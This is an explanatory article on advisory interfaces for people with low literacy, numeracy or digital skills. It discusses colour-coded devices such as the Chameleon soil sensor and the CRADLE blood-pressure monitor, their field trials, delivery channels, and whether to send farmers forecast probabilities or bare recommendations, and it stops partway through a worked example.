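# AI advice for people with low digital literacy: interfaces that do not require users to interpret data

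## Users, channels and the step from a reading to an action

Advisory services for farmers, health workers and households increasingly base their advice on data from sources such as soil probes, weather models, and AI models trained on text or photographs. Many people who receive this advice have little schooling, little practice with phones, or no training in reading numbers and charts. Designers have responded with interfaces that do not require users to interpret data, that is, to work out what a measurement or an estimate means for their own decision. For example, a device can show a coloured light instead of a number, or a farmer can hear a recorded message about what to do that week.

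Part of the demand comes from a shortage of people who could explain the data in person. Agricultural extension services, which send advisers to farms, have fewer than one adviser for every 750 farmers in India and every 1,000 in Kenya, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), an account of five AI services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Phones are much easier to find. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 84% of people aged 10 and over own one (ITU, 2026). But phone owners may still be unable to use the advice they receive, for reasons that vary from person to person.

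### Four separate difficulties

Low literacy is difficulty in reading text. A vegetable seller who cannot read a leaflet may still price a mixed basket in her head, compare two bars on a chart and send voice notes. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women. Surveys in richer countries use a stricter standard. *Unequal Skills Unequal Lives* (Meierkord, 2025) reports that one in four adults across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, scores at Level 1 or below in literacy. People at that level typically struggle to find a single stated fact in a short text.

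Low numeracy is difficulty in using numbers. A clerk with low numeracy might write good letters, book train tickets online and see from a graph that prices have risen, but be unable to work out how much pesticide to mix into 15 litres of water when the label gives the dose for 20. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, numeracy or both. Since one in four have low literacy, this implies that roughly six adults in a hundred read adequately but have trouble with numbers.

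Low graph literacy is difficulty getting information from charts. A shopkeeper who keeps accurate accounts, reads the newspaper and pays suppliers by phone may still assume that the taller of two bars shows the larger amount, even when the bars are in charts with different scales. The OECD treats graph reading as part of numeracy, a skill that adults at Levels 2 and 3 have, so its numeracy scores do not show how many people can calculate but cannot read a chart.

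People with low digital literacy have little ability or practice in finding, entering and using information on phones or computers. They may still read and calculate well. A retired teacher who plots graphs on paper, for example, may never have installed an app. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 93% of people in the European Union used the internet at least weekly in 2025, yet 40% lacked basic digital skills. Worldwide figures are scarce. According to ITU's *Internet users’ digital skills uneven* (2025), only eight countries have reported overall skill levels under the current international method. In those countries, between 16% and 74% of internet users have at least basic skills.

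To count as having basic digital skills, a person must report at least one recent activity in each of five areas: communication, problem solving, safety, content creation, and information and data. Someone who messages relatives every day but has never changed a privacy setting could fail this test. ITU found that at least three-quarters of internet users had basic communication skills in every country with data on them, so someone without basic skills overall may well be able to use voice notes. The international figures cover only internet users, and about two-thirds of people in low-income countries are not online.

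Difficulties with literacy, numeracy and problem solving often occur together. On average across the OECD, 18% of adults lack the most basic proficiency in all three, according to OECD's *Do adults have the skills they need to thrive*. That is well over half of the 31% who are weak in literacy or numeracy, so replacing text with numbers, or numbers with a chart, would not help most of this group.

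A small number of people in the 2023 survey could not take the test because they did not speak the language well enough, so the OECD estimated their scores from their background. Almost all of these estimates were at the bottom of the scale, although 31% of the people held a post-secondary qualification. Translation would probably help an educated user who does not speak the language well more than simplification would.

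### From a reading to an instruction

An interface can take over interpretation from the user in stages, as the example of a soil probe can illustrate. The probe measures soil water tension, the suction that roots must exert to pull water out of the soil, in kilopascals. The number rises as the soil dries. Suppose the display shows 40 kilopascals on a Monday.

A reading is the raw output of a sensor or model, such as the number 40 from a soil probe. Somebody has already decided where in the field to bury the probe and how deep, but the farmer must do nearly everything else. She has to know that a higher number means drier soil, judge whether 40 is dry for this crop, and weigh the chance of rain against the price of water.

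Now the display shows the word "moist" instead. This is a category, one of a few named or coloured classes into which readings are sorted (the Chameleon soil sensor, for example, uses coloured lights). The designer decides what counts as dry by setting the thresholds, the values at which the category changes. If these are 20 and 50 kilopascals, readings of 21 and 49 both appear as "moist", while a move from 49 to 51 changes the word. The farmer still decides what to do, but she can no longer tell whether her soil is close to a threshold. She also depends on the designer's assumptions about crop and soil. Lettuce suffers at tensions that maize tolerates, so "moist" can mean that a maize field has enough water but that a lettuce field should already have been irrigated.

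She gives up much of that decision too when the message is "no need to irrigate". A recommendation about what she should do contains a judgement about costs as well as soil. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the crop runs short of water before she next looks, and that the shortage would cost her $100. Waiting then costs $20 on average. A neighbour who pays $10 for canal water should irrigate, but a farmer who spends $40 on diesel to pump water should not, even if their soils are identical. One recommendation cannot suit both, and neither can tell from the wording whose costs the designer had in mind.

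The last stage is a detailed instruction, such as "check again on Thursday". The designer now also decides when the farmer should check, which requires a forecast of how fast the soil will dry. At 3 kilopascals a day, Monday's 40 becomes 49 by Thursday, just inside the moist class, and the instruction is sound. In a hot wind the soil might dry at 5 a day and reach the threshold on Wednesday. A farmer who had only the instruction would not see the numbers climbing faster, so she would need some other sign, such as wilting leaves or soil that feels dry.

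Detailed instructions help because they can replace a technical term with something to do. Farmerline, a company that advises African farmers by phone, found that "mulching" had no direct equivalent in languages such as Twi, so its service speaks of "putting dead leaves on your soil", according to GSMA's *Agronomic advisory enhanced by AI*. But an instruction this specific is useful only if the user can carry it out, and the designer often cannot know that. The service judges what the crop needs, but the household still has to work out what it can afford. Collis and colleagues report that in a survey of more than 800 farmers who used the services in Kenya and Bihar, half of those who had not applied the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies.

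Each stage leaves the user with less to interpret, but also less to check the advice against. Over-trust means following wrong automated advice because the user believes it more than its accuracy warrants, and under-trust means rejecting automated advice that is right.

### Human-centred design

Because the designer now makes judgements that the user used to make, the designer needs to know a lot about the user. The usual framework for this is ISO 9241-210, an international standard for the human-centred design of interactive systems. The current version, from 2019, describes four activities that a design team repeats until the product meets its users' needs.

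The team first studies the context of use: who the users are, what they are trying to do, with what equipment and in what surroundings. For the soil probe, this would turn up facts such as glare on the screen at midday, a phone that three people share, or a canal that delivers water only on Tuesdays. From these facts the team specifies requirements, which should be specific enough to test. "A farmer who cannot read can tell within ten seconds whether to irrigate today" is specific enough, while "easy to use" is too vague. The team then produces a design, perhaps a sketch or a cardboard mock-up, and evaluates it with users against the requirements. If the design fails, the team returns to whichever activity went wrong. For example, if farmers understand the light but cannot get water until Tuesday, the team has to return to the context of use, because a clearer light will not help.

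Satisfaction scores are a poor way to evaluate these services compared with watching whether people from the intended group take the right action. The services in Kenya and Bihar averaged 60 on a scale that subtracts the share of unhappy users from the share of enthusiastic ones, against 46 for digital farm services worldwide. Yet 33% of farmers in the same survey reported that the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling reported this more often. Collis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was better educated than smallholders in general (30% had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification), so the figure for typical smallholders could well be higher.

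### Channels

Advice also has to reach the user, and each channel demands a different phone, a different amount of reading and a different connection.

| Channel | Phone | Reading | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS (text message) | Any mobile phone | Needed, in the language and script of the message | Mobile signal |
| Interactive voice response (IVR) | Any phone | None | Signal steady enough for a call |
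| WhatsApp | Smartphone | Some, to find and open the chat; voice notes and pictures can carry the advice | Internet |
| Smartphone app | Smartphone with free storage | Usually some, for menus and forms | Internet to install and update; some apps then work offline |

SMS is cheap, and the message stays on the phone, where the user can reread it or show it to somebody else. But a single message holds only 160 characters in the Latin alphabet, and only 70 in scripts such as Devanagari, which Hindi uses.

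An IVR service is an automated phone call that plays recordings and takes answers by keypad or speech. It suits people who cannot read, but they must remember the spoken options long enough to choose between them, and they have no record to consult after the call. Collis and colleagues note that answers over the phone have to be short and simple, whereas an app can include images and video. A service can take calls from users or send push messages, which are texts or recordings sent without a request from the user. Push messages require the least digital skill, but users cannot ask questions through them.

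WhatsApp lets people converse using text, photographs and voice notes in an app that many smartphone owners already use to talk to their families. A dedicated app gives the designer the most freedom but generally takes the most effort to use, because users have to find it, install it, perhaps create an account and learn its menus.

Farmerline has adopted several of these in turn. It began with push voice messages in local languages, then added an IVR menu that farmers could call, an AI model that answers spoken questions on the same toll-free line, and later a WhatsApp chatbot. The phone line works on basic phones in 27 languages. The chatbot was at first available only in English, and GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, describes its main users as commercial farmers, crop buyers and other confident smartphone owners. The company reports 8.5 million interactions and calls across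 the whole service, and says a little over 6,000 farmers have used the chatbot. The chatbot is clearly a small part of the operation, though its exact share can't be calculated from these figures because the first is a count of contacts and the second a count of people.

Sharma and Dhull (2026) observe in *Generative AI and Chatbot-Based Advisory Systems in Agricultural Extension* that older farmers, women and people with little schooling often cannot rely on a text interface. Bharat-VISTAAR, the public advisory platform that India launched in February 2026, centres on an ordinary phone call. The services in Kenya and Bihar mostly settled on a phone line for people with basic handsets and WhatsApp or an app for people with smartphones.

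Network coverage is no longer the main obstacle to the internet-based channels. ITU estimates that about 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G signal. It also estimates that in low-income countries only 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone of any kind and 32% of the population uses the internet. In Africa, mobile broadband covers 92% of the population, but 28% use mobile internet on their own device, according to GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates* (2026). The price of a handset is the largest barrier in the low- and middle-income countries that GSMA (2026) surveyed, followed by a lack of digital skills. At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76% of a month's income. Prices have risen sharply since then because demand from AI data centres has raised the price of memory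 chips.

Access also varies within countries and within households. Across low- and middle-income countries, 73% of men and 64% of women own a smartphone, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*. Business Recorder reports that the figures in Pakistan are 57% and 40%, and that many women there go online by borrowing a male relative's phone. If a service sends its advice to that phone, the relative sees or hears it first. He becomes an intermediary, a person who operates the tool or explains its advice to the user. The woman who tends the crop then depends on him to tell her, for example, that she should check the soil on Thursday.

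## Coloured lights and charts that turn measurements into categories

People who cannot interpret a number may be able to act on a colour. Researchers have studied several colour displays in the field, including the Chameleon soil sensor, the CRADLE Vital Signs Alert blood pressure monitor, and the leaf colour chart, a plastic strip that helps farmers judge how much nitrogen a crop needs.

### The Chameleon soil sensor

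The Chameleon has small sensors that stay buried at three or four depths, and a portable reader with one light for each depth. *A soil water and solute learning system for small-scale irrigators in Africa* (Stirzaker, Mbakwe and Mziray, 2017) gives the thresholds for each colour. Blue means the soil at that depth is wet (below 25 kilopascals of tension), green means it is moist enough for most plants (25 to 50), and red means it is dry (above 50).

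Each sensor contains a porous material packed between two electrodes. Water moves between the soil and this material until the suction is the same in both, so the material dries as the soil does and its electrical resistance rises. The developers matched resistance to suction using tensiometers, which measure suction directly. The reader device can therefore convert resistance to suction in kilopascals, and then to a colour.

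Tension reflects how hard roots have to pull to get water, so a red light means much the same for a plant in clay as for one in sand. A display of water content, the share of the soil's volume that is water, would need different thresholds for each type of soil, and somebody would have to identify the soil first. Clay that is a quarter water can be too dry for a crop, because much of that water clings in tiny pores, while sand with the same water content would be very wet.

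In *Soil water sensors that display colours as thresholds for action*, Stirzaker and Driver (2024) note that shallow-rooted crops, or crops at a sensitive stage of growth, may need water before the soil reaches 20 kilopascals, when the light is still blue. They also acknowledge that stress doesn't begin at the same point in all plants. They set green at about 20 to 50 kilopascals because many irrigation studies recommend watering vegetables somewhere in that range, and started red at 50 because stress rises quickly after that. In 2017 green started at 25, so soil at 22 kilopascals was classed as "wet" then and is classed as "moist" now.

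Stirzaker and colleagues began the design by asking what minimum information a farmer needs to make a better irrigation decision. They then asked how to provide it most simply, and how people get from data to understanding and then to knowledge. This starting point excludes most of what irrigation manuals teach. The usual method calculates a crop's water requirement from evaporation, rainfall, rooting depth and several other quantities, each of which somebody has to measure or guess. Even a correct answer may be useless to a farmer who floods her field from an earthen canal, because she has no practical way to apply exactly 27 millimetres. But she can skip a turn if she knows the soil is still wet.

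### The field study at Kiwere

Stirzaker and colleagues tried the Chameleon on five irrigation schemes in Tanzania, Zimbabwe and Mozambique, with 20 farmers on each. The farmers also received the FullStop, a funnel buried among the roots. When irrigation water soaks down far enough, it collects in the funnel and raises a flag above the ground. The funnel also keeps a sample of the water. Project staff tested it for salt and, with strips that change colour, for nitrate, the form in which crops take up most of their nitrogen.

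Staff told the farmers what the colours meant and did not advise them to change anything. But the explanation was not completely neutral, because staff said that blue at every depth meant the soil was "probably too wet".

The fullest results come from Kiwere in Tanzania, where the farmers were growing tomatoes and the lights stayed blue at all depths for most of the season. In interviews, all 20 farmers said they had cut irrigation in response to the Chameleon, and none was unsure how to read it. Their combined total fell from 56 irrigations a week to 28. Eleven of the 20 said they had changed nothing in response to the FullStop, while four now stopped irrigating when its flag went up. Seven did not know which fertiliser to use, and five wanted more training.

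One likely reason for the contrast is that a row of blue lights suggested a single, low-risk action, which was to skip a turn at irrigating. Kiwere farmers could generally get water on demand, so they could make up for a skipped turn if the lights went red. The FullStop gave them a flag, a nitrate colour and a salt reading to interpret together. Nitrate can fall because the crop is taking it up, which is good and requires no action. It can also fall because too much water is washing it below the roots, in which case the farmer should use less water, and buying more fertiliser would waste money. Farmers may have found the FullStop's colours easy enough to see but still have had to do most of the interpretation themselves.

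The count of 11 also understates what the FullStop contributed. The interviewers allowed each farmer one answer per question, so a farmer who cut irrigation because of both devices may have credited only the Chameleon. One farmer noticed that when the Chameleon stayed blue, the nitrate strip soon went from purple to white. He skipped some irrigations and saw greener new growth on his tomatoes, and others copied him. The lights alone would have given him little reason to irrigate less, because water made up only 0.3% of the cost of growing tomatoes at Kiwere.

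The study had no control group. Farmers reported that their tomato and onion yields had doubled, but the wider project was also working on markets and on how the schemes were run, and a team member came every week or two to discuss the readings. The fall in irrigation is easier to believe than the doubling of yields, because it followed directly from what the farmers saw, and two of them noticed more water reaching the plots downstream. Results might also differ where farmers have less choice about when to irrigate. At Mkoba in Zimbabwe, the shared canal runs one day a week, and a farmer who skips that day must wait a week.

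Later evidence covers more people but has some of the same weaknesses. Stirzaker and Driver, who developed the system, report on 358 farmers at 15 schemes in Tanzania and Malawi. The farmers estimated that yields had risen on 70% of the surveyed crops in Tanzania and 63% in Malawi, compared with what they remembered harvesting before. None blamed a poor harvest on misleading information from the sensors, though farmers might well not know when a sensor had misled them.

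They also summarise a 2020 study by Mdemu and colleagues of one Tanzanian scheme. Over three years, farmers with sensors cut their water use by 65%, and neighbours without sensors cut theirs by 47%. This 18-point gap greatly understates the lights' effect if the neighbours were copying the sensor owners, but it is closer to the true effect if something else was leading the whole scheme to use less water. A comparison with schemes that had no sensors would help to separate these explanations.

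### Do people learn more from colours than from instructions?

Stirzaker and colleagues argue that farmers judge an instruction against their own experience and may ignore it if the two conflict. "Irrigate less" conflicts with the reasonable belief that extra water is a cheap way to protect a crop against a dry spell. With the lights, a farmer can test the idea on her own crop at little risk by skipping one irrigation turn, seeing whether the soil dries out, and then deciding about the next. What she learns may also apply to a new crop or a hotter month, when an old instruction would be out of date.

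What farmers did without being told offers some support for this. The team had planned to spend at least a year familiarising people with the tools before suggesting any changes, but the farmers made changes within a season. The Kiwere farmer connected the blue lights with the white nitrate strip without instruction. In Zimbabwe, farmers told visitors which colours they thought one should aim for.

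None of these studies compared colours with plain instructions, so a weekly message to skip an irrigation turn might have saved just as much water. A good part of what farmers learned may also have come from project staff visits. People can understand a device and still stop using it. Stirzaker and colleagues describe an earlier South African study in which all 54 farmers and extension workers found the FullStop easy to understand, but small-scale farmers usually lost interest when the project money ended.

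This kind of learning also requires that mistakes do little harm, as when a farmer lets the soil dry for a few days to find out what a red light means. A medical display has to come with instructions about what to do, because a nurse cannot leave a patient untreated to learn what a light means.

### The CRADLE blood pressure monitor

The CRADLE device measures blood pressure and pulse in pregnant women and new mothers. In the trials, only health workers used it, some of them community workers with little formal training. It shows the numbers together with a coloured light and, for abnormal results, an arrow. The arrow points up to warn of high blood pressure and down to warn of shock, in which too little blood reaches the organs, often after heavy bleeding or during a severe infection. The device detects shock from the shock index, which is the pulse divided by the systolic blood pressure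 (the higher of the two blood pressure numbers). *Evaluation of a novel vital sign device to reduce maternal mortality* (Vousden, Lawley and colleagues, 2018) lists the thresholds.

| Light | Arrow | Trigger | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Up | Systolic 160 or more, or diastolic 110 or more | Severe high blood pressure |
| Yellow | Up | Systolic 140–159, or diastolic 90–109 | High blood pressure |
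| Green | None | Systolic below 140, diastolic below 90, and shock index below 0.9 | Normal |
| Yellow | Down | Shock index from 0.9 to just under 1.7 | Shock |
| Red | Down | Shock index 1.7 or more | Severe shock |

Suppose a woman who has just given birth has a blood pressure of 110 over 70 and a pulse of 100. Her blood pressure looks normal, but the index, her pulse divided by her systolic pressure, is 0.91, so the device shows a yellow light with a down arrow. The *FIGO recommendations on objective measurement of blood loss after birth*, from the international federation of obstetricians, explain that the heart speeds up to make up for lost blood before the pressure drops. The index can therefore rise while the blood pressure still looks normal. Without the light, a tired midwife would have to do the division herself and remember the threshold.

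El Ayadi, Nathan and colleagues (2016) chose the two shock thresholds in *Vital Sign Prediction of Adverse Maternal Outcomes in Women with Hypovolemic Shock*, using the records of 958 women in shock from bleeding. They wanted a lower threshold that would miss almost nobody and a higher one that would pick out the women in most danger. All the women whose deaths they could check had an index of 0.9 or more, but so did 95% of the whole sample. Only 14% of the women had an index of 1.7 or more, and 68% of the deaths were in this group. Because everyone in the sample was in shock, the records could not show how often a healthy pregnant woman would set off the yellow light.

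In a feasibility study by Vousden and colleagues in India, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, Indian nurses reported that most of their patients got a yellow light with a down arrow while looking perfectly well. One of the nurses' senior colleagues told staff to stop using the device for that reason. Anaemia, which is common in pregnancy, is one possible cause. The team rewrote the training so that staff would examine the woman before deciding whether to refer her. This meant health workers again had to do some of the interpretation that the light was supposed to do for them.

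The same thresholds can produce quite different results in another population. *A prospective case control study to evaluate shock index* found that, in refugee settings, only 3.2% of 2,163 people without symptoms got a yellow light with a down arrow.

Red lights got a better response. Health workers in the feasibility study logged 62 of them, and in 50 cases the woman received the best care available locally. Five women went to hospital later than they should have, and seven got no further treatment because they looked well. Only 68 of the 90 health workers filled in their logs, and many left gaps, so the true response may have been worse.

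A reassuring index also deserves some caution. Kuhrt, Janneh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating shock index for prediction of adverse maternal outcomes*, followed women with heavy bleeding or infection in three hospitals in Sierra Leone. Among those with bleeding, the index worked as the designers intended: one of the 87 women whose index stayed below 0.9 died, against nine of the 42 whose index reached 1.7. Among women with infection, however, the first reading was almost useless for predicting deaths. Of the 401 women with a first reading below 0.9, 19 died, as did 23 of the 443 with a first reading in the yellow range.

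The index also predicted death much less well in women with high blood pressure. This may be because a higher blood pressure lowers the index. A woman with a pulse of 120 and a systolic pressure of 150 has an index of 0.8, so she gets an up arrow for her blood pressure and no warning of shock, even if she is bleeding.

### Did the CRADLE lights save lives?

*Effect of a novel vital sign device on maternal mortality and morbidity* (Vousden, Lawley and colleagues, 2019) reports the first large trial, CRADLE-3. Ten areas in eight countries switched from their usual equipment to the new device one after another, in random order. Health workers also received training. Over 20 months and 536,223 deliveries, the team counted women who died, had eclampsia (seizures linked to high blood pressure) or needed an emergency hysterectomy.

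The rate fell from 79.4 to 72.8 per 10,000 deliveries, or 8%, before adjustment. In this kind of trial, more areas have the device in the later months, so any general improvement over time looks like an effect of the device. After adjustment for the trend in each area, the odds ratio was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 2.06), where a ratio below 1 would favour the device. The result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter in the odds to a doubling. Rates varied between areas and over time far more than the team had expected, and the trial could not show whether the device helped or harmed.

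Vousden and colleagues report a significant fall in emergency hysterectomies, but this finding depends on a statistical model they adopted because the planned one gave unstable results. The odds ratio was 0.21 in the new model but 0.87, and not significant, in the planned one. The raw rate barely changed, from 12.8 to 12.6 per 10,000. It seems unwise to rely much on this finding.

Referrals to higher-level care fell in five areas but rose 16-fold in Gokak, India. The team suspects that severe anaemia there was raising the shock index of women who had no symptoms. Such a rise could fill a hospital with women who do not need hospital care, so designers who apply a threshold to a new population ought to check how many alarms it triggers before distributing thousands of devices.

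One of the most encouraging results in CRADLE-3 was in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, where the primary outcome fell by 40%, according to *CRADLE-5*, the protocol for the next trial (Ridout, Moses and colleagues, 2023). This result helped persuade the health ministry to introduce the device across the country. The new trial covered eight rural districts and aimed to detect a reduction of at least 20% in a similar outcome that also included stillbirths.

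*Evaluating the real-world scale-up of the CRADLE Vital Signs Alert intervention* (Ridout, Moses and colleagues, 2025) reports no reduction in bad outcomes across 93,811 deliveries. 1.7% of women had a bad outcome before the device arrived and 1.6% afterwards, with a risk ratio of 1.01 (interval 0.87 to 1.16). This result is much more informative than that of CRADLE-3, because the interval excludes the 20% reduction that CRADLE-3 was designed to detect.

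Measurement did improve. Staff took vital signs 38% more often, and the share of readings ending in 0 or 5, a sign of rounding or guesswork, fell from 33% to 9%. Treatment seems to have been missing. A warning light does little for a woman who cannot then get the drug, blood or ambulance she needs. King's College London's *Use of blood pressure and pulse monitoring device shows promise* (2025) reports that facilities without lifesaving drugs such as magnesium sulphate, which treats eclampsia, were more likely to record deaths and other severe outcomes.

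The CRADLE device may do more good when combined with other measures. Kuhrt and colleagues cite the E-MOTIVE trial, in which a set of measures against bleeding that included the device cut the risk of severe bleeding, surgery for bleeding or death from bleeding by 60%. The trial does not show how much of this reduction was due to the lights.

There is much less evidence on people who are not health workers. *The CRADLE vital signs alert* (Nathan, Boene and colleagues, 2018) reports that health workers interviewed in several countries liked the device, and concludes that the lights helped women and their families understand the results and accept treatment. But of the 41 women and relatives interviewed, only the five in Nigeria lived where the device had lights. The other 36 were in Mozambique, where the study used a prototype without them.

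### Leaf colour charts

A leaf colour chart has panels that run from pale to dark green. The farmer holds it against a leaf, finds the closest match, and follows a rule of thumb about how much urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, to apply. Unlike a soil health card, which gives advice from a laboratory test, the chart lets the farmer check again whenever she likes. It needs no battery or network. But she has to do the measuring herself, and if she matches the leaf to the wrong panel, she will get the dose wrong.

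*Leaf Color Chart Distribution Pilot*, by PxD, an organisation that advises farmers by phone, describes a 2022 trial with cotton farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat. PxD supplied charts to 418 farmers in 32 villages through its own staff, a local charity, farm-supply dealers or other farmers. These farmers also received an instruction booklet and weekly phone messages for three weeks. Another 412 farmers received no chart.

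Farmers with charts reported using 35% less nitrogen than those without. Their yields averaged 11% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. PxD designed the pilot mainly to compare ways of distributing the charts, and warns that the pilot could not establish the charts' effects. It is plausible that the charts reduced nitrogen use, because many farmers in the region overuse subsidised fertiliser and the reduction seems to have come from them, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

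Among farmers who got the chart from PxD staff, a dealer or another farmer, 93% remembered receiving it, 82% still had it at the end, and 54% had used it during the season. Farmers who got it through the charity, which trained people in village meetings, were less likely to remember how it worked. Dealers and fellow farmers did well as distributors, but they tended to reach people with more education, so their results may not apply to farmers who cannot read the booklet.

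A larger trial in Maharashtra in 2024 was better designed to measure the effect. PxD recruited 1,253 cotton farmers in 60 villages and randomly assigned them to five groups. A control group of 421 received nothing. The other four groups, of about 208 farmers each, received the chart, in-person training and phone advice. Three of these groups were also offered about $5 an acre. One group would receive the money at the end of the season if they had used the chart, one received it at the start with no conditions, and one received it at the start on the understanding that they might lose it if they did not use the chart.

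The payments make it possible to separate two reasons for not using a chart. If unconditional money increased use, a shortage of cash may have been part of the problem, but if only the conditional payments did, farmers may have needed an incentive. Field staff also measured the leaves with a chlorophyll meter at about 55 and 75 days after sowing, so the trial did not have to rely entirely on farmers' memories. But every farmer with a chart also had training and phone advice, so the trial cannot isolate the chart's effect. Farmers in the control group could also have borrowed a neighbour's chart or copied what the neighbour did, as happened with the Chameleon at Kiwere, which would make the charts look less effective than they were.

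### Hard cases

**Readings on either side of a threshold.** The woman in the earlier example, with a systolic pressure of 110, gets a yellow light at a pulse of 100. At 98 her index is 0.89 and the light is green, although her condition is practically the same. The Chameleon also has the problem that its makers cannot get every sensor to change colour at exactly the same tension. Stirzaker and Driver reply that sensors differ from each other less than the soil does over a short distance. That is a fair defence for irrigation, where the farmer will look again in a few days and a small delay does little harm, but it would be a poor one for a woman who is about to go home after giving birth.

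Grouping readings always loses some information, but a display can keep more of it than three colours do. The salt meter that accompanies the Chameleon has four small lights in each of four colours, so a farmer can see that her soil is at the top of the green band without reading a number. The CRADLE device shows the blood pressure and pulse as well as the light, but a health worker who wants to know how close a patient is to a shock warning still has to divide one by the other.

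Three lights at different depths, each with three possible colours, can show 27 combinations, and only three of those are the same colour all the way down. If the top light is red, the middle one green and the bottom one blue, a mature crop with deep roots can still find water, but a seedling in the same soil may be about to die. If the top light is blue and the bottom one red, a young crop is doing well, because water reaches its roots without carrying fertiliser down past them. But if that pattern lasts for months without rain, salt can build up around the roots.

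The farmer still has to know how deep her roots go and what has happened over the past few weeks. She can learn this by watching the lights, as Stirzaker and Driver intend, but she is still interpreting data. A single light showing the average would be easier to read, but it would hide the difference that matters to the seedling.

People with the most common form of colour blindness have trouble telling red from green. The Chameleon uses these colours for "dry" and "moist", and the position of a light shows only its depth, so it doesn't help users tell the two readings apart. The CRADLE device is somewhat better because it also has arrows, and the one for shock flashes. A user who cannot see the colour can still tell that something is wrong and in which direction. But yellow and red warnings use the same arrows, so that user would have to judge how serious the warning is from the numbers.

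Nathan, Vousden and colleagues (2018), in *Development and evaluation of a novel Vital Signs Alert device*, tested versions of the display on 88 clinicians, students and others in India, the UK and Canada. They dropped a blue light for shock because people did not understand it, but Chameleon users quickly learned that blue means wet. This counts against Stirzaker and Driver's claim that colour is "a universal language". People seem to know some associations already, such as blue for water and red for danger, and have to learn the rest.

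Green normally leads people to do nothing, so a false green from a faulty sensor can go unnoticed for a long time. A farmer using a Chameleon has some chance of spotting one. Soil holds little water between 20 and 50 kilopascals, the green band, so a thirsty crop should dry the soil past that range fairly quickly. If the light for a sensor near the surface stays green through weeks of hot, dry weather, or does not turn blue after she floods the field, she has reason to suspect the sensor. She would only notice this if she had been following the colours over time.

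A midwife taking a single reading has no such pattern to go on, and a small error can mislead her. If the device overestimated the systolic pressure by 10, the woman with a true pressure of 110 and a pulse of 100 would have an index of 0.83 and a green light. The wrong cuff can cause such an error. Nathan and colleagues tried a single cuff meant to fit most arm sizes and rejected it because it gave readings that were significantly too high in women with large arms. By the end of CRADLE-3, staff had reported 180 of the 3,868 devices as broken, most often because of a failed battery, a leaking valve or a torn cuff. People tend to notice these faults, and the count would leave out any device that kept working but gave wrong readings.

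## Whether to give people a recommendation or a forecast

A soil probe or a blood pressure monitor measures current conditions, but a farmer choosing a sowing date needs to know about future rain, and even the best weather model can give only a probability. The designer of an advisory service therefore has to decide whether to pass that probability on. The service could send a forecast, such as "there is a 3 in 10 chance that a crop sown this week will fail", or a recommendation that leaves out the probability, such as "sow this week".

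### The argument for a bare recommendation

The argument for sending only the recommendation is that users with little schooling cannot interpret the data and the system can, so the system should decide and send them only its decision.

The first premise is easy to accept if "data" means the raw output of a weather model, such as rainfall amounts for many places on many days. Few people of any education could work out a sowing date from that. But a probability of crop failure is already an interpretation of the output. The user only has to understand one probability and weigh it against what she could gain or lose. Some people will get this wrong, and how many depends on the wording and the setting.

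The second premise is reasonable for weather. A good model can use a century of rainfall records and the current state of the atmosphere, while a farmer usually has only her own experience and what her neighbours tell her.

Even so, the conclusion follows from these two premises only if the system also knows everything else that bears on the decision. The two neighbours with identical soils needed different advice because one paid more for water, which the system did not know.

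### What the adviser does not see

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) reject this third premise in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They point out that farmers differ in their land, access to seed and fertiliser, and experience with particular crops. A farmer with irrigation or drought-tolerant seed can risk sowing before a possible dry spell. A household where someone has a job outside farming can take more risk than one that lives entirely off its fields. A 30% chance that the first rains will stop again may be too much for one family but acceptable to another. A message such as "the rainy season is not expected to start in the next two weeks" does not give both families the information they need.

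Their formal argument rests on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. Suppose a service sends "sow" whenever the probability of failure is below 40%, and "wait" otherwise. Anyone who knows the probability and the rule can work out the message, but the message does not reveal the exact probability. Blackwell proved that the fuller information is then at least as good for every decision-maker, whatever her costs and aims. A farmer who knows the probability can apply the service's rule herself and follow the same recommendation, so she cannot do worse, and she may find a decision that suits her better.

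The theorem also works in the other direction. If one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision-maker, somebody could produce the second from the first by discarding or scrambling part of it.

Aitken and colleagues apply this to weather messages in their Proposition 1. If a forecast is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events happen, then each farmer does at least as well on average with the probabilities as with a yes-or-no message derived from them. They call removing information "coarsening" and advise forecasters to avoid it. The average is over many forecasts, so in a single season a farmer who uses the probabilities sensibly can still lose her crop while a neighbour who ignores them does well.

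The proof assumes that the farmer understands the probability and makes the best choice given what she knows, so it does not address the first premise of the opposing argument. If enough people misread the probability, a cruder message could serve them better. How many is enough depends on how much harm each mistake does.

### A worked example

Suppose two farmers are deciding whether to sow now or wait. The rains seem to have started, but there is a 30% chance that they will stop and a crop sown now will fail, which would cost either farmer 5,000 rupees. Waiting removes this risk but shortens the growing season. That would cost farmer A only 1,000 rupees, because she has a fast-growing variety to sow later, but it would cost farmer B 3,000 rupees, because he would have to give up his most profitable crop.

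Meteorologists' standard method for such choices is the cost-loss rule, which Allan Murphy used in 1977 to compare the value of different kinds of forecast. Under this rule, the farmer should wait if the probability of failure is greater than the cost of waiting divided by the loss from failure.

| | Farmer A | Farmer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Average cost of planting now (0.3 × 5,000) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
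| Wait if the probability of failure is above | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Better choice at 0.3 | Wait | Plant |
| Average cost of choosing wrongly | 500 | 1,500 |

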